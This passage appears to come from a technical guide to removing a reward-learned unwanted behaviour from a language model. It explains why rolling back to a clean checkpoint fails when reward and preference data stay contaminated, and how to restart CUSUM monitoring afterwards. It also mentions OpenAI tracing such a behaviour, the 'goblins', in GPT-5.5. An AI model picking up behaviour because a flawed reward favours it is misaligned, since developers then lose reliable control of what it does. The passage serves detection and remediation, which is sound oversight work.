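A clean checkpoint will drift again if the cause remains. If the developer returns to the week 0 model but keeps the same reward and weekly resets, the behaviour will be back at 27% after another twelve weeks. It may return sooner, because the reward model retains what it learned from the contaminated period. If the reward advantage it gives the behaviour has doubled, the return to 27% will take only six weeks.

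The developer therefore has to find every place where the contamination persists, including stored preference records and model outputs, because training on them would bring the behaviour back. A reference model that averages recent checkpoints also has to be rolled back, since it would pull a restored policy towards the contaminated versions. The developer also needs to check agents' saved notes and any successor model already in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI traced the cause of the goblins.

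After cleaning these up, the developer should reset the CUSUM total to zero and repeat the original test and the search for side effects. Ten bad responses in 1,000 would match the original rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The developer should use larger samples for the first few updates after the restart, because a missed cause will at first add only a few bad responses per 1,000.
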